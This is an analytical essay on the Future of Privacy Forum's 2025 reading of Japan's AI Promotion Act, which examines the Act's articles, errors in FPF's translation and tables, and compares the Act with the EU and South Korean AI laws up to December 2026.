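# The Future of Privacy Forum's reading of Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act

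## The Future of Privacy Forum and Japan's first AI law

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025, is the country's first statute written specifically for artificial intelligence. Its full official title states its purpose, which is to promote the research, development and use of AI-related technologies. The Act sets out principles, assigns tasks to the government and creates a Cabinet body to steer that work, but it contains no penalties. In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that works on data and technology policy, published an analysis of the Act with a table comparing it with the AI laws of the European Union and South Korea. FPF called the Japanese law "innovation-first". By December 2026 Japan was preparing to add binding duties and penalties for providers of the most capable AI.

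### The organisation

Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded FPF in 2008. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, was previously chief privacy officer at the advertising company DoubleClick and at AOL. FPF is a charity under American tax law, with offices in Washington, Brussels and Singapore. On its *About* page, FPF says it brings together corporate leaders, academics, civil society and regulators. Its corporate membership includes tracking of new laws, meetings with peers and a members' portal. In its *2024 Annual Report*, FPF reports more than 220 member organisations and calls itself "a public voice for balanced, technology-optimistic policy".

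Much of the money comes from those members. FPF lists annual fees of $10,000 for start-ups and non-profits, $25,000 for a seat on its advisory board, and $100,000 or more for the top tier, where FPF staff visit members to brief their management. Foundations pay for some programmes, including the one on young people and education, which the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative support. The US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy have given grants for research on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse or share data while protecting the people in it. When FPF opened its Center for AI in 2024, the founding council included staff of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, alongside professors, a Connecticut state senator and a member of Italy's data protection authority.

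FPF says none of this buys influence over what it writes. In *About FPF* (2022) it denied being "the policy voice of any group of companies" and claimed complete control over its projects and publications. In an April 2025 letter, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the US Senate Commerce Committee, accused FPF of having used federal grants to help the Biden administration regulate AI, and of quietly retitling a press release about those grants after President Trump took office. He therefore saw a bias towards regulation, although a reader might expect FPF's membership fees to bias it the other way. His letter concerned American politics and has no bearing on Japan. The membership probably affects FPF's choice of questions more than its verdicts. Most of those questions are ones a company's compliance department would ask: what a law requires, of whom, and what happens to those who ignore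 it.

FPF opened its Asia-Pacific office, which produced the Japan analysis, in Singapore in August 2021. In *FPF Launches Asia-Pacific Region Office*, FPF announced that the first director was Clarisse Girot, a data protection specialist who had worked for the French regulator. Josh Lee Kok Thong succeeded her in 2022. He had worked on AI governance at Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, where he "helped drive Singapore's approach to AI regulation", according to his profile at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

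The office first worked on data protection, especially cross-border transfers of personal data and differences between national rules on consent. It and the Asian Business Law Institute published reports on those consent rules for 14 jurisdictions. It later took up AI, and in 2024 FPF published a study of how Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were approaching generative AI. On its page *The Asia-Pacific Team*, the office promises "strict neutrality", including between models of regulation, and rules out lobbying. A council of companies active in the region advises it on its activities. FPF as a whole is somewhat less detached. In 2024 it gave the government of Singapore, which has preferred testing tools and voluntary frameworks to a general AI law, an award for its "pragmatic" work on AI governance.

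### The two documents of July 2025

The longer of the two is a blog post, *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. Its first part goes through the Act's provisions, its second compares them with the EU and South Korean laws, and a short final part discusses where regulation in the region may be heading. The other document, FPF's *Comparative table* (2025), is twelve pages long and compares the three laws on eleven criteria, from definitions and scope to penalties and support for innovation. This July table reuses some wording from *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025), a table of the EU and South Korean laws that FPF published in May.

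FPF says its post builds on an earlier analysis of the draft law, which it had shared only with its members. That analysis is probably the policy brief on "Japan's Bill" listed as recommended reading in *Global AI Legislation* (2025), a briefing sheet for a session Lee co-led at FPF's advisory board meeting in June. Two interns in the Asia-Pacific office, Darren Ang and James Jerin Akash, helped with the first draft of the post. FPF based its summary of the Act on an English machine translation, which it warns "may contain inaccuracies", and it tells readers who need legal advice to consult a lawyer qualified in Japan.

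The most important limitation is the translation, because the force of a Japanese statutory duty can depend on a single verb ending. In FPF's post, businesses need only "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, but in its table they "are required to cooperate". The Japanese title that the post gives for the Act also ends in words meaning "outline of a bill", and one cell of the table still refers to "Japan's AI promotion bill". These slips are small, but they suggest that FPF carried over some material from its work on the bill, and that anyone relying on its wording for a particular duty should check the statute.

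Neither document recommends anything. FPF does not say whether Japan should add penalties, and it does not urge other governments to copy the Act. It describes and compares, and towards the end of the post it predicts that companies will face little compliance work for now, though the national AI plan that the Act requires may bring more. Phrases such as "landmark move" suggest some warmth, but the post is an analysis for people who have to follow the law, and citing it as advocacy for the Japanese model would be a mistake.

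### A statute with soft contents

Soft law refers to guidelines and principles that a state issues but cannot enforce. Hard law refers to binding statutory rules, usually backed by sanctions. Japan's Act doesn't fit neatly into either category. Parliament passed it, so it is hard law in form, but it sets no fines. FPF describes it both ways. It introduces the EU and South Korean acts as the "other two" hard-law frameworks, which makes the Japanese Act the third, but later describes Japan's choice as "softer regulation building on existing voluntary guidelines". The law firm White & Case, in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, writes that the Act serves to "promote, and lightly regulate, AI".

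FPF classes the Act as a fundamental law (*kihonhō*), a Japanese type of statute that sets out principles and the government's duties in some field and leaves the detailed rules to later measures. FPF notes that AI policy under the Act has to fit with Japan's existing fundamental laws on science and technology and on the digital society. A fundamental law lets the government fill in the details as it learns more, but makes it harder for people to know in advance what the state may ask of them. While the bill was still before parliament, Clifford Chance complained in *Japan's Inaugural AI Regulations* (2025) that its abstract language left the extent of the government's authority over businesses unclear.

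A second Japanese device is the duty to make efforts (*doryoku gimu*), which obliges a person or company to try to do something but has no consequences for those who fail. Japanese legislators use it often, though it may look to a foreign reader like a duty in name only. FPF reads the businesses' duty to cooperate as a duty of this kind, but its own table contradicts this reading.

How much such provisions achieve depends on how people respond to them, so the distinction between hard and soft law can be misleading. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no hard law among the five Japanese instruments it examined, more than a year after parliament had passed the Act. Yet it coded every positive provision in a 2026 guideline on government procurement as a requirement or as enforcement, even though the guideline creates no enforceable duty.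 A Japanese interviewee explained that companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey", and that they comply because they want to win bids and contracts. One interviewee is weak evidence for a claim about a whole business culture, though the study reports similar cases from Chile and the United Arab Emirates. If the claim is right, a Japanese law without penalties may constrain companies more than the same text would elsewhere.

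### How Japan came to legislate

Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government announced Japan's first AI strategy in March 2017, eight years before the country had an AI law. A second strategy, in June 2019, emphasized research and training people, and an April 2022 revision focused on putting AI systems into use, according to the Washington think tank CSIS (2025). CSIS blames the repeated rewriting on structural problems within the government.

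The rules for companies were guidelines. FPF names two non-binding sets, the "Governance Guidelines for the Implementation of AI Principles" of 2022 and the "AI Business Operator Guidelines" of 2024. General statutes continued to apply to harmful uses of AI. The International Bar Association, in *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, describes official guidance on how the Copyright Act and the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, Japan's general data protection law, apply to generative AI. It treats that guidance, the 2024 guidelines and the new Act as parts of one framework.

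FPF presents the Act as growing out of this soft-law tradition. But according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Japanese government signalled in early 2024 that it preferred strong AI regulation, in line with the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. It turned to a lighter approach as other large countries began to treat strict rules as an obstacle to innovation, and it could change its position again.

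The ambition that prevailed was to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country". FPF attributes the phrase to the government and to a 2024 white paper. In its report on the bill's passage, the IAPP attributes a white paper on AI to the Liberal Democratic Party, which then led the government. These are probably the same document, in which case the slogan began as a party position.

The Act grew out of concern about low private investment in AI. FPF cites a summary of the Act by Japan's Cabinet Office, according to which such investment in Japan was a fraction of that in the United States, China or the United Kingdom. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, an annual collection of statistics on the field, ranked Japan 12th in the world on this measure. FPF calls the Act a "strategic intervention" to reverse the trend.

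The Cabinet approved the bill in late February 2025, according to JD Supra's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation in 2025*; AlgeriaTech gives the day as 28 February. The House of Representatives passed it in April, after its Cabinet committee had attached a call for stronger protection against deepfakes and explicit content. The House of Councillors passed it on 28 May, making Japan, by FPF's count, the second major economy in the Asia-Pacific region with a comprehensive AI law, after South Korea. Japan promulgated the Act on 4 June, according to Hogan Lovells (2025), and most of it took effect the same day. The chapters on the national AI plan and the new Cabinet body took effect on 1 September, the date CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* gives for the Act's full entry into force.

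FPF attributes the government's decision to pass this kind of law, rather than stay with guidelines or follow the EU, to a doctrine that Japanese officials call "agile governance". The reasoning is that AI changes quickly, so detailed statutory rules will soon be out of date and may block useful work in the meantime. Under this approach, a statute should set the goals and institutions and leave the detail to guidelines, which officials can revise without returning to parliament. Lee gave the IAPP a second explanation. He said Japanese authorities tend to treat penalties as a last resort, pointing to their enforcement of the data protection law. Policymakers might therefore believe that a law without fines would be enough to keep companies in line with the existing guidelines. Seth Hays of the consultancy APAC GATES added that the Act leaves room for the government to develop an enforcement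 mechanism later.

Lee thought that other countries in the region might follow Japan and South Korea in building their AI laws around state support for research and development. But he told the IAPP that this would depend on whether people came to see the two countries' laws as driving AI innovation and digital growth. FPF was a little bolder in July, when it wrote that the region appeared to be "starting a trend". Lee's caution seems more justified. Japan ranked only 12th in private investment when it had no AI statute, so a strict AI law cannot have kept investors away, and the Act had no such burden to remove. It could instead signal government support and give investors some assurance about future rules. FPF itself concedes that data, computing power, talent and the general ease of doing business will also help decide where the money goes.

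## July 2025: how FPF read the Act's duties, bodies and enforcement

FPF wrote its analysis before an official English text of the Act existed. The translation on the government's Japanese Law Translation website, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), is dated 22 August 2025, about a month after FPF published. The mistaken Japanese title in FPF's post belongs to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Bill on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technology*, so FPF may have machine-translated this outline instead of the Act. FPF's summary closely matches the official translation on the Act's structure and institutions, but it is less reliable on what companies have to do and what happens if they don't.

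The Act has only 28 articles. The first ten set out its purpose, its principles and the responsibilities of each part of society. Articles 11 to 17 list tasks for the state, such as promoting research, sharing computing facilities and training specialists. Article 18 provides for the AI Basic Plan, and Articles 19 to 28 create the AI Strategic Headquarters.

The Cabinet Office explained this design in *Bill on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technology (Provisional Title)* (2025), a paper it wrote in January for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. It argued that the existing basic law on science dealt only with research and the one on the digital society only with the use of information, while AI moves from laboratory to market too quickly for separate policies. Neither law dealt with national security. The Cabinet Office modelled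 the bill on a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, which covers its field from research to practical use.

### What counts as AI

Article 2 defines AI-related technology by its function. The definition covers technology needed to replace human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, as well as technology for information systems that use such methods to turn inputs into outputs. FPF calls this a "unique approach" and notes that Japan did not adopt the OECD definition that inspired the EU's. FPF thinks Japan chose non-technical wording so that the definition would last.

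The approach is less unusual within Japan. The Cabinet Office followed two existing laws, on self-driving vehicles and smart farming, which describe a technology by the human abilities it replaces. Officials did not name a particular task because they mainly had general-purpose AI in mind. They wrote "inference" where the vehicle law uses "prediction", since AI does more than forecast, and they added "intellectual" to exclude the five senses. They considered the looser definition in a 2016 data law too unclear.

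FPF sums up the second half of the definition as "the systems that use them", which is too narrow. The Cabinet Office meant that half to include chips that speed up training, tools for cleaning data and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. This breadth matters little while the Act imposes only light duties, but it would matter more if parliament attached heavier ones to the same definition.

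### Principles and roles

FPF lists five principles under Article 3, one for each paragraph: alignment with existing basic laws, promotion, comprehensive advancement, transparency and international leadership. The Cabinet Office counted four because it treated the first paragraph as a link to those laws. More importantly, FPF's summary of "promotion" leaves out an industrial aim. Article 3 aims to keep the ability to research and develop AI in Japan and to make the country's AI industries more competitive.

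FPF describes transparency as necessary to prevent misuse. Article 3 requires measures to ensure transparency but does not specify who must take them, and it gives nobody a right to information. The Cabinet Office was thinking of measures such as watermarking, controls that keep personal data out of training, and telling those concerned how developers collect data. Its examples of misuse include training a model to help amateurs write malware and an employee typing customers' details into an AI system without knowing who will receive them.

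The concern about misuse complicates the label "innovation-first". The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the AI Bill*, which contains the investment ranking that FPF cites, gives two reasons for legislating: Japan is behind in AI, and many of its people are anxious about it. It cites a 2023 KPMG survey in which 77% of respondents in Japan thought AI needed regulation, a higher share than in the United States, Germany or China. Only 13% thought existing rules were enough for people to use AI safely. FPF reports only the lag, but the two reasons are connected, because the Cabinet Office partly blamed public anxiety for the low use of AI. FPF is right that promotion comes first, but the government also saw some protection as a way to promote AI.

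Articles 4 to 8 give roles to five groups, and FPF describes most of these roles accurately. The national government is to draw up AI policy and use AI in its own administration, while local governments are to make policies suited to their areas. Research institutes are to do research, spread the results and train specialists. Businesses are to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and citizens are to learn about the technology. FPF omits a safeguard in Article 6, which obliges national and local governments to respect researchers' independence when they make AI policy for universities.

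### The Headquarters and the Basic Plan

FPF calls the AI Strategic Headquarters the centrepiece of the new structure. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and a minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member, so it is in effect the Cabinet. The Cabinet Office does the staff work. It wanted a separate body because the existing councils for science and for digital policy each dealt with only part of the field.

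The Headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, promotes its implementation and coordinates other important AI measures. Article 18 requires the plan to set out the government's basic policy and the measures the government should take. The Prime Minister submits the draft to the Cabinet for a decision and then publishes the plan without delay. The same procedure applies to any changes. Article 18 gives parliament no role, and Cabinet approval is unlikely to be much of a check because the same ministers sit in both the Cabinet and the Headquarters.

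FPF does not discuss Article 25, which covers whose help the Headquarters may seek. The Headquarters may request documents, opinions and explanations from the heads of ministries, local governments and various public corporations. It may also ask anyone else when it finds this "particularly necessary", a power the Cabinet Office expected to use for hearings with outside experts. The Japanese text uses a softer verb for these outsiders (*irai suru*, to ask a favour of someone) than for public bodies (*motomeru*, to request or call for).

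The Headquarters makes and coordinates policy. It has no power to inspect or punish, although FPF introduces it under the heading of "governance and enforcement". Article 25 does not let it order a company to hand over documents. Article 16 assigns inquiries into harmful uses of AI to the national government as a whole.

### What businesses must do

FPF's post and table, as noted above, disagree about whether businesses must cooperate with government measures or need only "endeavor" to. In the post FPF calls this duty the "sole direct obligation" on businesses, yet further on it writes that the Act "does not impose any direct obligations on private actors". Only the table matches the statute. In Japanese Law Translation's Japanese text of the Act, the verb for businesses differs from the one for research institutes and citizens:

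| Group | Japanese wording | Official translation | FPF's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research institutes (Article 6) | 協力するよう努める | endeavor to cooperate | expected to cooperate |
| Businesses (Article 7) | 協力しなければならない | must cooperate | endeavor to cooperate |
| Citizens (Article 8) | 協力するよう努める | endeavor to cooperate | expected to cooperate |

In Article 7, the word "endeavor" applies only to businesses' duty to become more efficient and create new industries by using AI. Their duty to cooperate with government measures is mandatory. Both duties are in one sentence, so a machine translation, or a hurried summary of one, could easily have made "endeavor" apply to both.

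Officials chose the stronger verb deliberately. It was already in the January 2025 draft, where the Cabinet Office called the provision a duty to cooperate (*kyōryoku gimu*). The Office explained that it was making this demand explicit because businesses link research to everyday life. It repeated the wording after the Act passed. In its November 2025 slides, *State of Deliberations in the AI Strategy Expert Panel* (2025), the one-page summary of the Act gives a separate line to the rule that businesses must cooperate.

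Neither verb carries a penalty, so a company that ignores a ministry's request pays no fine on either reading, but its legal position differs. A company with a duty to make efforts can answer that it tried, or that it had good reasons to put other things first. Under Article 7, a flat refusal is probably a breach of statute. That gives officials a stronger legal basis for pressing a company to change its practices, and it matters to companies whose own policies require them to obey the law even when breaking it carries no fine. Parliament could also add a penalty later without first creating the duty.

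The Act does not define cooperation, so it is hard to say how much Article 7 requires. The duty covers whatever AI measures the national and local governments choose to implement. Jiji Press, in *Government to Publish Names of Malicious Businesses* (2025), reported in January that the government was considering making AI businesses responsible for cooperating, including by supplying information, so answering an official survey is a likely example.

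It is less clear whether Article 7 requires businesses to follow government guidelines. Officials could argue that it does, because Article 13 instructs the government to draw up guidelines, and doing so counts as one of its measures. But the Cabinet Office itself described such guidelines as having no compulsory force, so Article 7 is unlikely to turn every recommendation into a legal duty. One Asia Lawyers, in *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026), regard Article 7 as in substance the only provision addressed to companies, but warn that it would be a mistake to do nothing, because guidelines fill the gaps the Act leaves.

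The duty in Article 7 applies to anyone who intends to provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in a business, not only to AI developers. A restaurant planning to take bookings through a chatbot therefore falls under it. FPF's definition of business operators also includes such users. The Cabinet Office saw no need to distinguish companies that already use AI from those that are about to start.

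### Naming companies

FPF presents "name and shame" as part of how the Act is enforced, but the Act has no clause on naming companies. In its post, FPF attributes the idea to Japanese news outlets, which had reported that the government would probably be able to publish companies' names in serious cases. In its table, FPF omits the attribution and writes that the "only sanctions envisaged" are part of such a mechanism, so anyone who read only the table would expect to find a naming clause in the Act.

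Article 16, headed "Research and Study", instructs the government to follow trends in AI, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and consider what to do about them. The government is then to give guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and others, or take "other necessary measures". FPF writes that this empowers the government, but the article only gives it tasks, with no added power to enter premises, demand documents or order a company to change a product.

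The news reports that FPF mentions probably go back to January 2025. On 20 January Jiji Press reported, citing government officials, that the planned bill would let the government publicly name businesses in malicious cases. The government would first investigate cases that existing law could not deal with and give the business guidance. The officials ruled out penalties and improvement orders. The plans were still at an early stage. Public consultation on the expert panel's draft proposals ran until 23 January, more than a month before the bill reached parliament, according to *Reading the New AI Law* (Fukuoka, 2025).

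The bill had no such clause. The version of Article 16 that parliament passed matches the Cabinet Office's January draft word for word. The Cabinet Office's notes on the article mention public alerts, new policies and changes to existing rules, but not the publication of names. Either officials dropped the idea or they believed that the general wording would cover it. The second may well be true, since a public alert about a harmful service is of little use unless it names the service. But warning users is different from publishing a company's name to punish it, and the company would probably have better grounds for challenging the punishment. FPF's post fairly reflects this uncertainty by calling the power "likely", but its table does not.

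FPF argues that publicly naming companies would work because Japanese business culture values reputation highly. It concedes that the mechanism "may appear toothless" beside the EU's fines, but thinks damage to a brand could still be a powerful deterrent. It gives no example. None could be expected under the Act itself, which had been in force for less than two months, but examples from other fields of Japanese regulation would be relevant. The best evidence would be that companies named by officials changed their behaviour sooner than companies that had done much the same but were dealt with privately. Evidence that customers left after a company was named would also help.

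Any such evidence would have to separate concern for reputation from other motives. If companies obey ministries mainly to win bids and contracts, as the Japanese interviewee suggested, publication would add little to private guidance.

Naming also deters only those with a reputation to lose. According to Jiji Press, the cases the government wanted to investigate included the use of AI for cyberattacks and fraud, and people who commit these crimes rarely operate under a well-known brand. For deepfake pornography, the House of Representatives Cabinet Committee called instead for strict policing under existing laws and stronger requests to websites to delete illegal material, in its *Supplementary Resolution on the AI Bill* (2025). FPF's argument is most convincing for large Japanese companies that sell to the public.

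### Foreign companies

FPF writes in its table, without citing an article, that the Act "applies primarily to domestic actors and currently has no extraterritorial reach". The Act has no clause that extends it to conduct abroad, which is probably what FPF meant, but it also has none that exempts foreign companies. In Japanese Law Translation's version, Article 7 applies to "any person" who intends to provide products or services that use AI, with no mention of nationality or place of business. A foreign company that offers a chatbot to people in Japan fits that description, and applying Japanese law to a service offered in Japan is hardly extraterritorial.

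The background to the bill supports the wider reading. The lower house committee noted in its resolution that most of the generative AI services used in Japan were foreign, and the Cabinet Office wrote that companies supply AI products across borders. A law that left these companies out would miss much of the AI that people in Japan use. Enforcement is harder, since a developer with no office in Japan can ignore guidance more easily than a domestic company can, and the Act gives officials no means of making it respond. But a foreign company that read FPF's table as exempting it would be taking a risk.

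### How the Act can change

FPF expected any further change to come from the AI Basic Plan. The plan can affect companies because it contains the government's AI measures, and Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with such measures. FPF's softer reading of Article 7 hides this connection. But the plan is a Cabinet decision, so the government would have to go back to parliament to create a fine or a new binding duty for companies.

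FPF does not mention Article 2 of the supplementary provisions, which anticipates such a step. It requires the government to review the Act in light of international trends and other social and economic changes, and to take measures if it finds them necessary. The article sets no deadline. In the official translation, the government is to review "the extent to which this Act is in effect", but the Japanese refers to how the Act's implementation is going.

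The Cabinet Office told the Cabinet Legislation Bureau that it expected to use this clause if risks that were not yet apparent emerged or seemed likely to. The government would then consider how to respond, including through new legislation. It would also monitor other countries' actions so that Japan did not fall behind. Seth Hays's remark to the IAPP that the Act leaves room for an enforcement mechanism therefore has a basis in the text.

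The clause commits the government to a review, not to any particular result, so FPF could reasonably have given it little weight. But leaving it out made the plan look like the main way the Act could expand. According to One Asia Lawyers, the government's second AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet approved in July 2026, itself includes a promise of "active and constant review" of Japan's AI rules, including the Act.

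## July 2025: FPF's comparison with the EU and South Korean laws

FPF places the three laws on a spectrum. It puts the EU's AI Act at the precautionary end and likens it to product-safety legislation, because companies must meet detailed requirements before putting certain systems on the market and face heavy fines if they don't. It sees Japan's Act, at the other end, as a law for economic growth. South Korea's AI Framework Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, takes what FPF calls a "middle course", combining state support for the AI industry with EU-style duties for a limited set of uses.

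### How the three laws work

The EU law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans some uses and leaves the least risky systems unregulated. Most duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or tools for one of eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. For chatbots and deepfakes, the law requires only disclosure. South Korea's law has one main category, "high-impact" AI, which covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and that operate in one of ten listed areas. The government can add to the list by decree. Japan's law does not classify AI by risk.

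FPF counts eight practices that the EU bans, among them social scoring and the indiscriminate scraping of faces from the internet. Neither the Japanese nor the South Korean law bans any use of AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later added EU bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

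The EU also has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, and providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties. South Korea has no such category and instead sets a threshold based on computing power. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single calculations) over a system's entire training. Operators of systems above it may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Japan's Act has no equivalent.

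FPF sees the governing bodies as a similarity between the three laws, since each law sets up a central body to coordinate AI policy. CMS's *Japan AI Act and EU AI Act, same name but false siblings?* (2025) draws a similar parallel between Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters and the EU's AI Office, but adds that only the EU body can investigate and punish. South Korea's ministry also has such powers, and can inspect premises, demand data and order a company to correct a fault. The three bodies are therefore alike only in policy-making, which matters less to a company than investigation and enforcement.

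All three laws support innovation, but South Korea's covers it at the greatest length. According to FPF, it provides for training data, data centres, start-ups and industrial clusters. The EU relies mainly on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision. FPF gave August 2026 as the deadline for each member state to have one, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives August 2027. According to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), South Korea was the first country to combine a national strategy, industrial policy and regulation in one AI statute. "Middle course" is therefore a slightly misleading description, because it implies that promotion and regulation are opposites, whereas South Korea promotes AI at least as actively as Japan does and also regulates it.

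### A hiring tool under each law

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €1 billion uses AI to rank job applicants. The EU AI Act classifies this use as high-risk because Annex III lists employment. The Act lets a provider argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but that would be hard to show for a tool that helps decide who gets an interview.

FPF lists the duties in Articles 9 to 15 but does not make clear which company bears them. They fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If the company built its own tool, it must run a risk management system and check the quality of its data, since records of past hiring may reflect old prejudices. It must also write technical documentation and instructions for the tool's operators, and ensure that the tool keeps logs. A person must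 be able to oversee the tool, which must also be accurate, robust and secure.

If the company bought the tool, the vendor has these duties. The company is a "deployer" with lighter duties under Article 26, such as telling applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant may also be able to ask the company to explain the system's role.

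Article 99 sets three ceilings for fines, each with a fixed amount and a share of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion the ceilings are:

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million | 7% | €70 million |
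| Most other duties, including those for high-risk AI | €15 million | 3% | €30 million |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% | €10 million |

The middle row applies to the hiring tool. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*, a reprint of the article, places the provider's duties in that tier, so the maximum is €30 million. The top tier would apply only if the company also used AI in a way the Act bans, such as to read its employees' emotions. FPF writes that EU fines "can range from" €7.5 million to €35 million, or from 1% to 7% of turnover, but does not mention that the higher figure counts for large companies, so a reader could easily take €35 million as the most that any company would pay.

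South Korea's law also lists job screening. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes "employment and loan assessments" under high-impact AI. Article 34 requires plans for managing risk and for explaining the system's results, measures to protect users, human supervision, and records of the operator's safety measures.

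However, the employer may have none of these duties. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the Korean law exempts "users", meaning those who receive AI products or services, from its duties. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports that the government's draft decree counted companies that use AI in hiring as users. The vendor would then have the Article 34 duties, and the employer would not even have to explain its use of the tool. An employer that built a tool only for itself is probably outside the law too, because FPF's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* defines developers as businesses that both develop and provide AI systems. This could change, since the ministry's guidelines are not legally binding and are likely to evolve, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

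The Seoul law professor Sangchul Park criticises this arrangement in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). EU law protects the people an AI system affects, whereas most of the Korean duties protect its users. In the hiring example the user is the employer, so the law protects a large company from its software supplier and does little for the applicant. Park argues that the employer could protect itself by contract, and that safety rules should cover everyone at risk, as environmental laws do.

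The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, or roughly 0.002% of the company's turnover. FPF's earlier post lists three grounds for a fine: ignoring a ministry order, failing to give users the required notice, and failing to appoint a local representative. Neglecting the Article 34 duties is not one of them, so the ministry could fine the vendor for that only if it disobeyed an order to comply. Littler's *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law* gives the threshold for needing a local representative as global revenue of one trillion won (about $681 million), so a foreign vendor as large as the company in this example would need one if it had no office in the country.

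Japan's Act does not require the company to test, document or explain its hiring tool. The company has only a general duty under Article 7 to cooperate with government measures, and the Act sets no fine. Applicants still have some protection because Japan's data protection law, the APPI, covers their personal data whether or not a company processes it with AI. FPF makes this point about data protection law in both Japan and South Korea, but only in the last lines of its post.

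### What applied by December 2026

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. Park calls it the world's first fully implemented general AI law, since the EU was still phasing in its own. In July 2026 the EU postponed its deadlines for high-risk AI. The duties for AI in employment and the other Annex III areas now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national systems for assessing products.

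The delay may permanently exempt some hiring tools. High-risk systems already on the market or in service when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A private employer that installs a tool in 2026 and does not change its design may therefore never have to meet Articles 9 to 15.

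South Korea has postponed enforcement instead. The US government's International Trade Administration reports a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry will generally not investigate or fine companies except in serious cases, such as deaths or human-rights violations. So in December 2026 an employer with a badly managed hiring tool was unlikely to pay a fine under an AI-specific law in any of the three jurisdictions. On this point, the EU and South Korea were much closer to Japan than readers of FPF's comparison would have expected.

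The laws themselves have converged less. The EU kept the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and the associated fines, and the National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause. The EU did soften one duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now they must take measures to support that understanding. This is closer to a Japanese duty to make efforts, though still binding.

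The contrast with Japan has grown for the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* puts the maximum fine for their providers at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. FPF's table cites only Article 99 and omits this fine. The fine applies to the same group of companies for which Japan is now preparing penalties.

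The Omnibus also requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on the AI systems it supervises, including company names and any penalties. The EU now has a statutory rule on naming companies and Japan's Act does not, although FPF presented "name and shame" as Japan's alternative to EU-style enforcement.

### Errors in FPF's account

FPF's table gives an outdated EU definition of an AI system, taken from the Commission's 2021 proposal. It covers software developed with techniques listed in Annex I, such as machine learning and statistical approaches. The adopted text, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describes a "machine-based system" that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs. It lists no techniques, and Annex I of the adopted law lists product-safety legislation instead. A company that relied on the table might wrongly count ordinary statistical software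 as AI.

The table's Korean definition is also unreliable. It describes a system that "simulates the human cognitive process", while CSET's translation refers to the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment. FPF's earlier post on the Korean law had quoted wording almost identical to CSET's. The row on definitions is not in FPF's May table, so FPF probably added it in a hurry in July.

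These mistakes weaken FPF's claim that Japan's definition is unique. The three definitions are more alike than the table suggests. Neither Japan's definition nor the EU's final one names techniques, and both Japan's and South Korea's start from human mental abilities.

The post also gets two dates wrong. The EU law took effect on 1 August 2024, not 2 August, and began to apply on 2 February 2025, not in January. Both dates had passed by the time FPF published, so the errors matter little. FPF was right that the timetable runs until 2030, since the last compliance deadline in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) is 31 December of that year. None of these errors undermines the three-model comparison, because it depends on the duties and penalties, which FPF described accurately in outline.

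### Whether the laws share a goal

FPF argues that the three laws share the goal of responsible AI (the "what") and differ only in their approach (the "how"). It infers "a global consensus on the desired ethical outcomes for AI" because all three refer "explicitly or implicitly" to principles such as transparency, fairness and safety. CMS also finds the principles very close, and attributes human-centric safety and social inclusion to Article 3 of the Japanese Act. Article 3 mentions transparency, but none of its five paragraphs is about fairness or inclusion, so much of the agreement has to be implicit.

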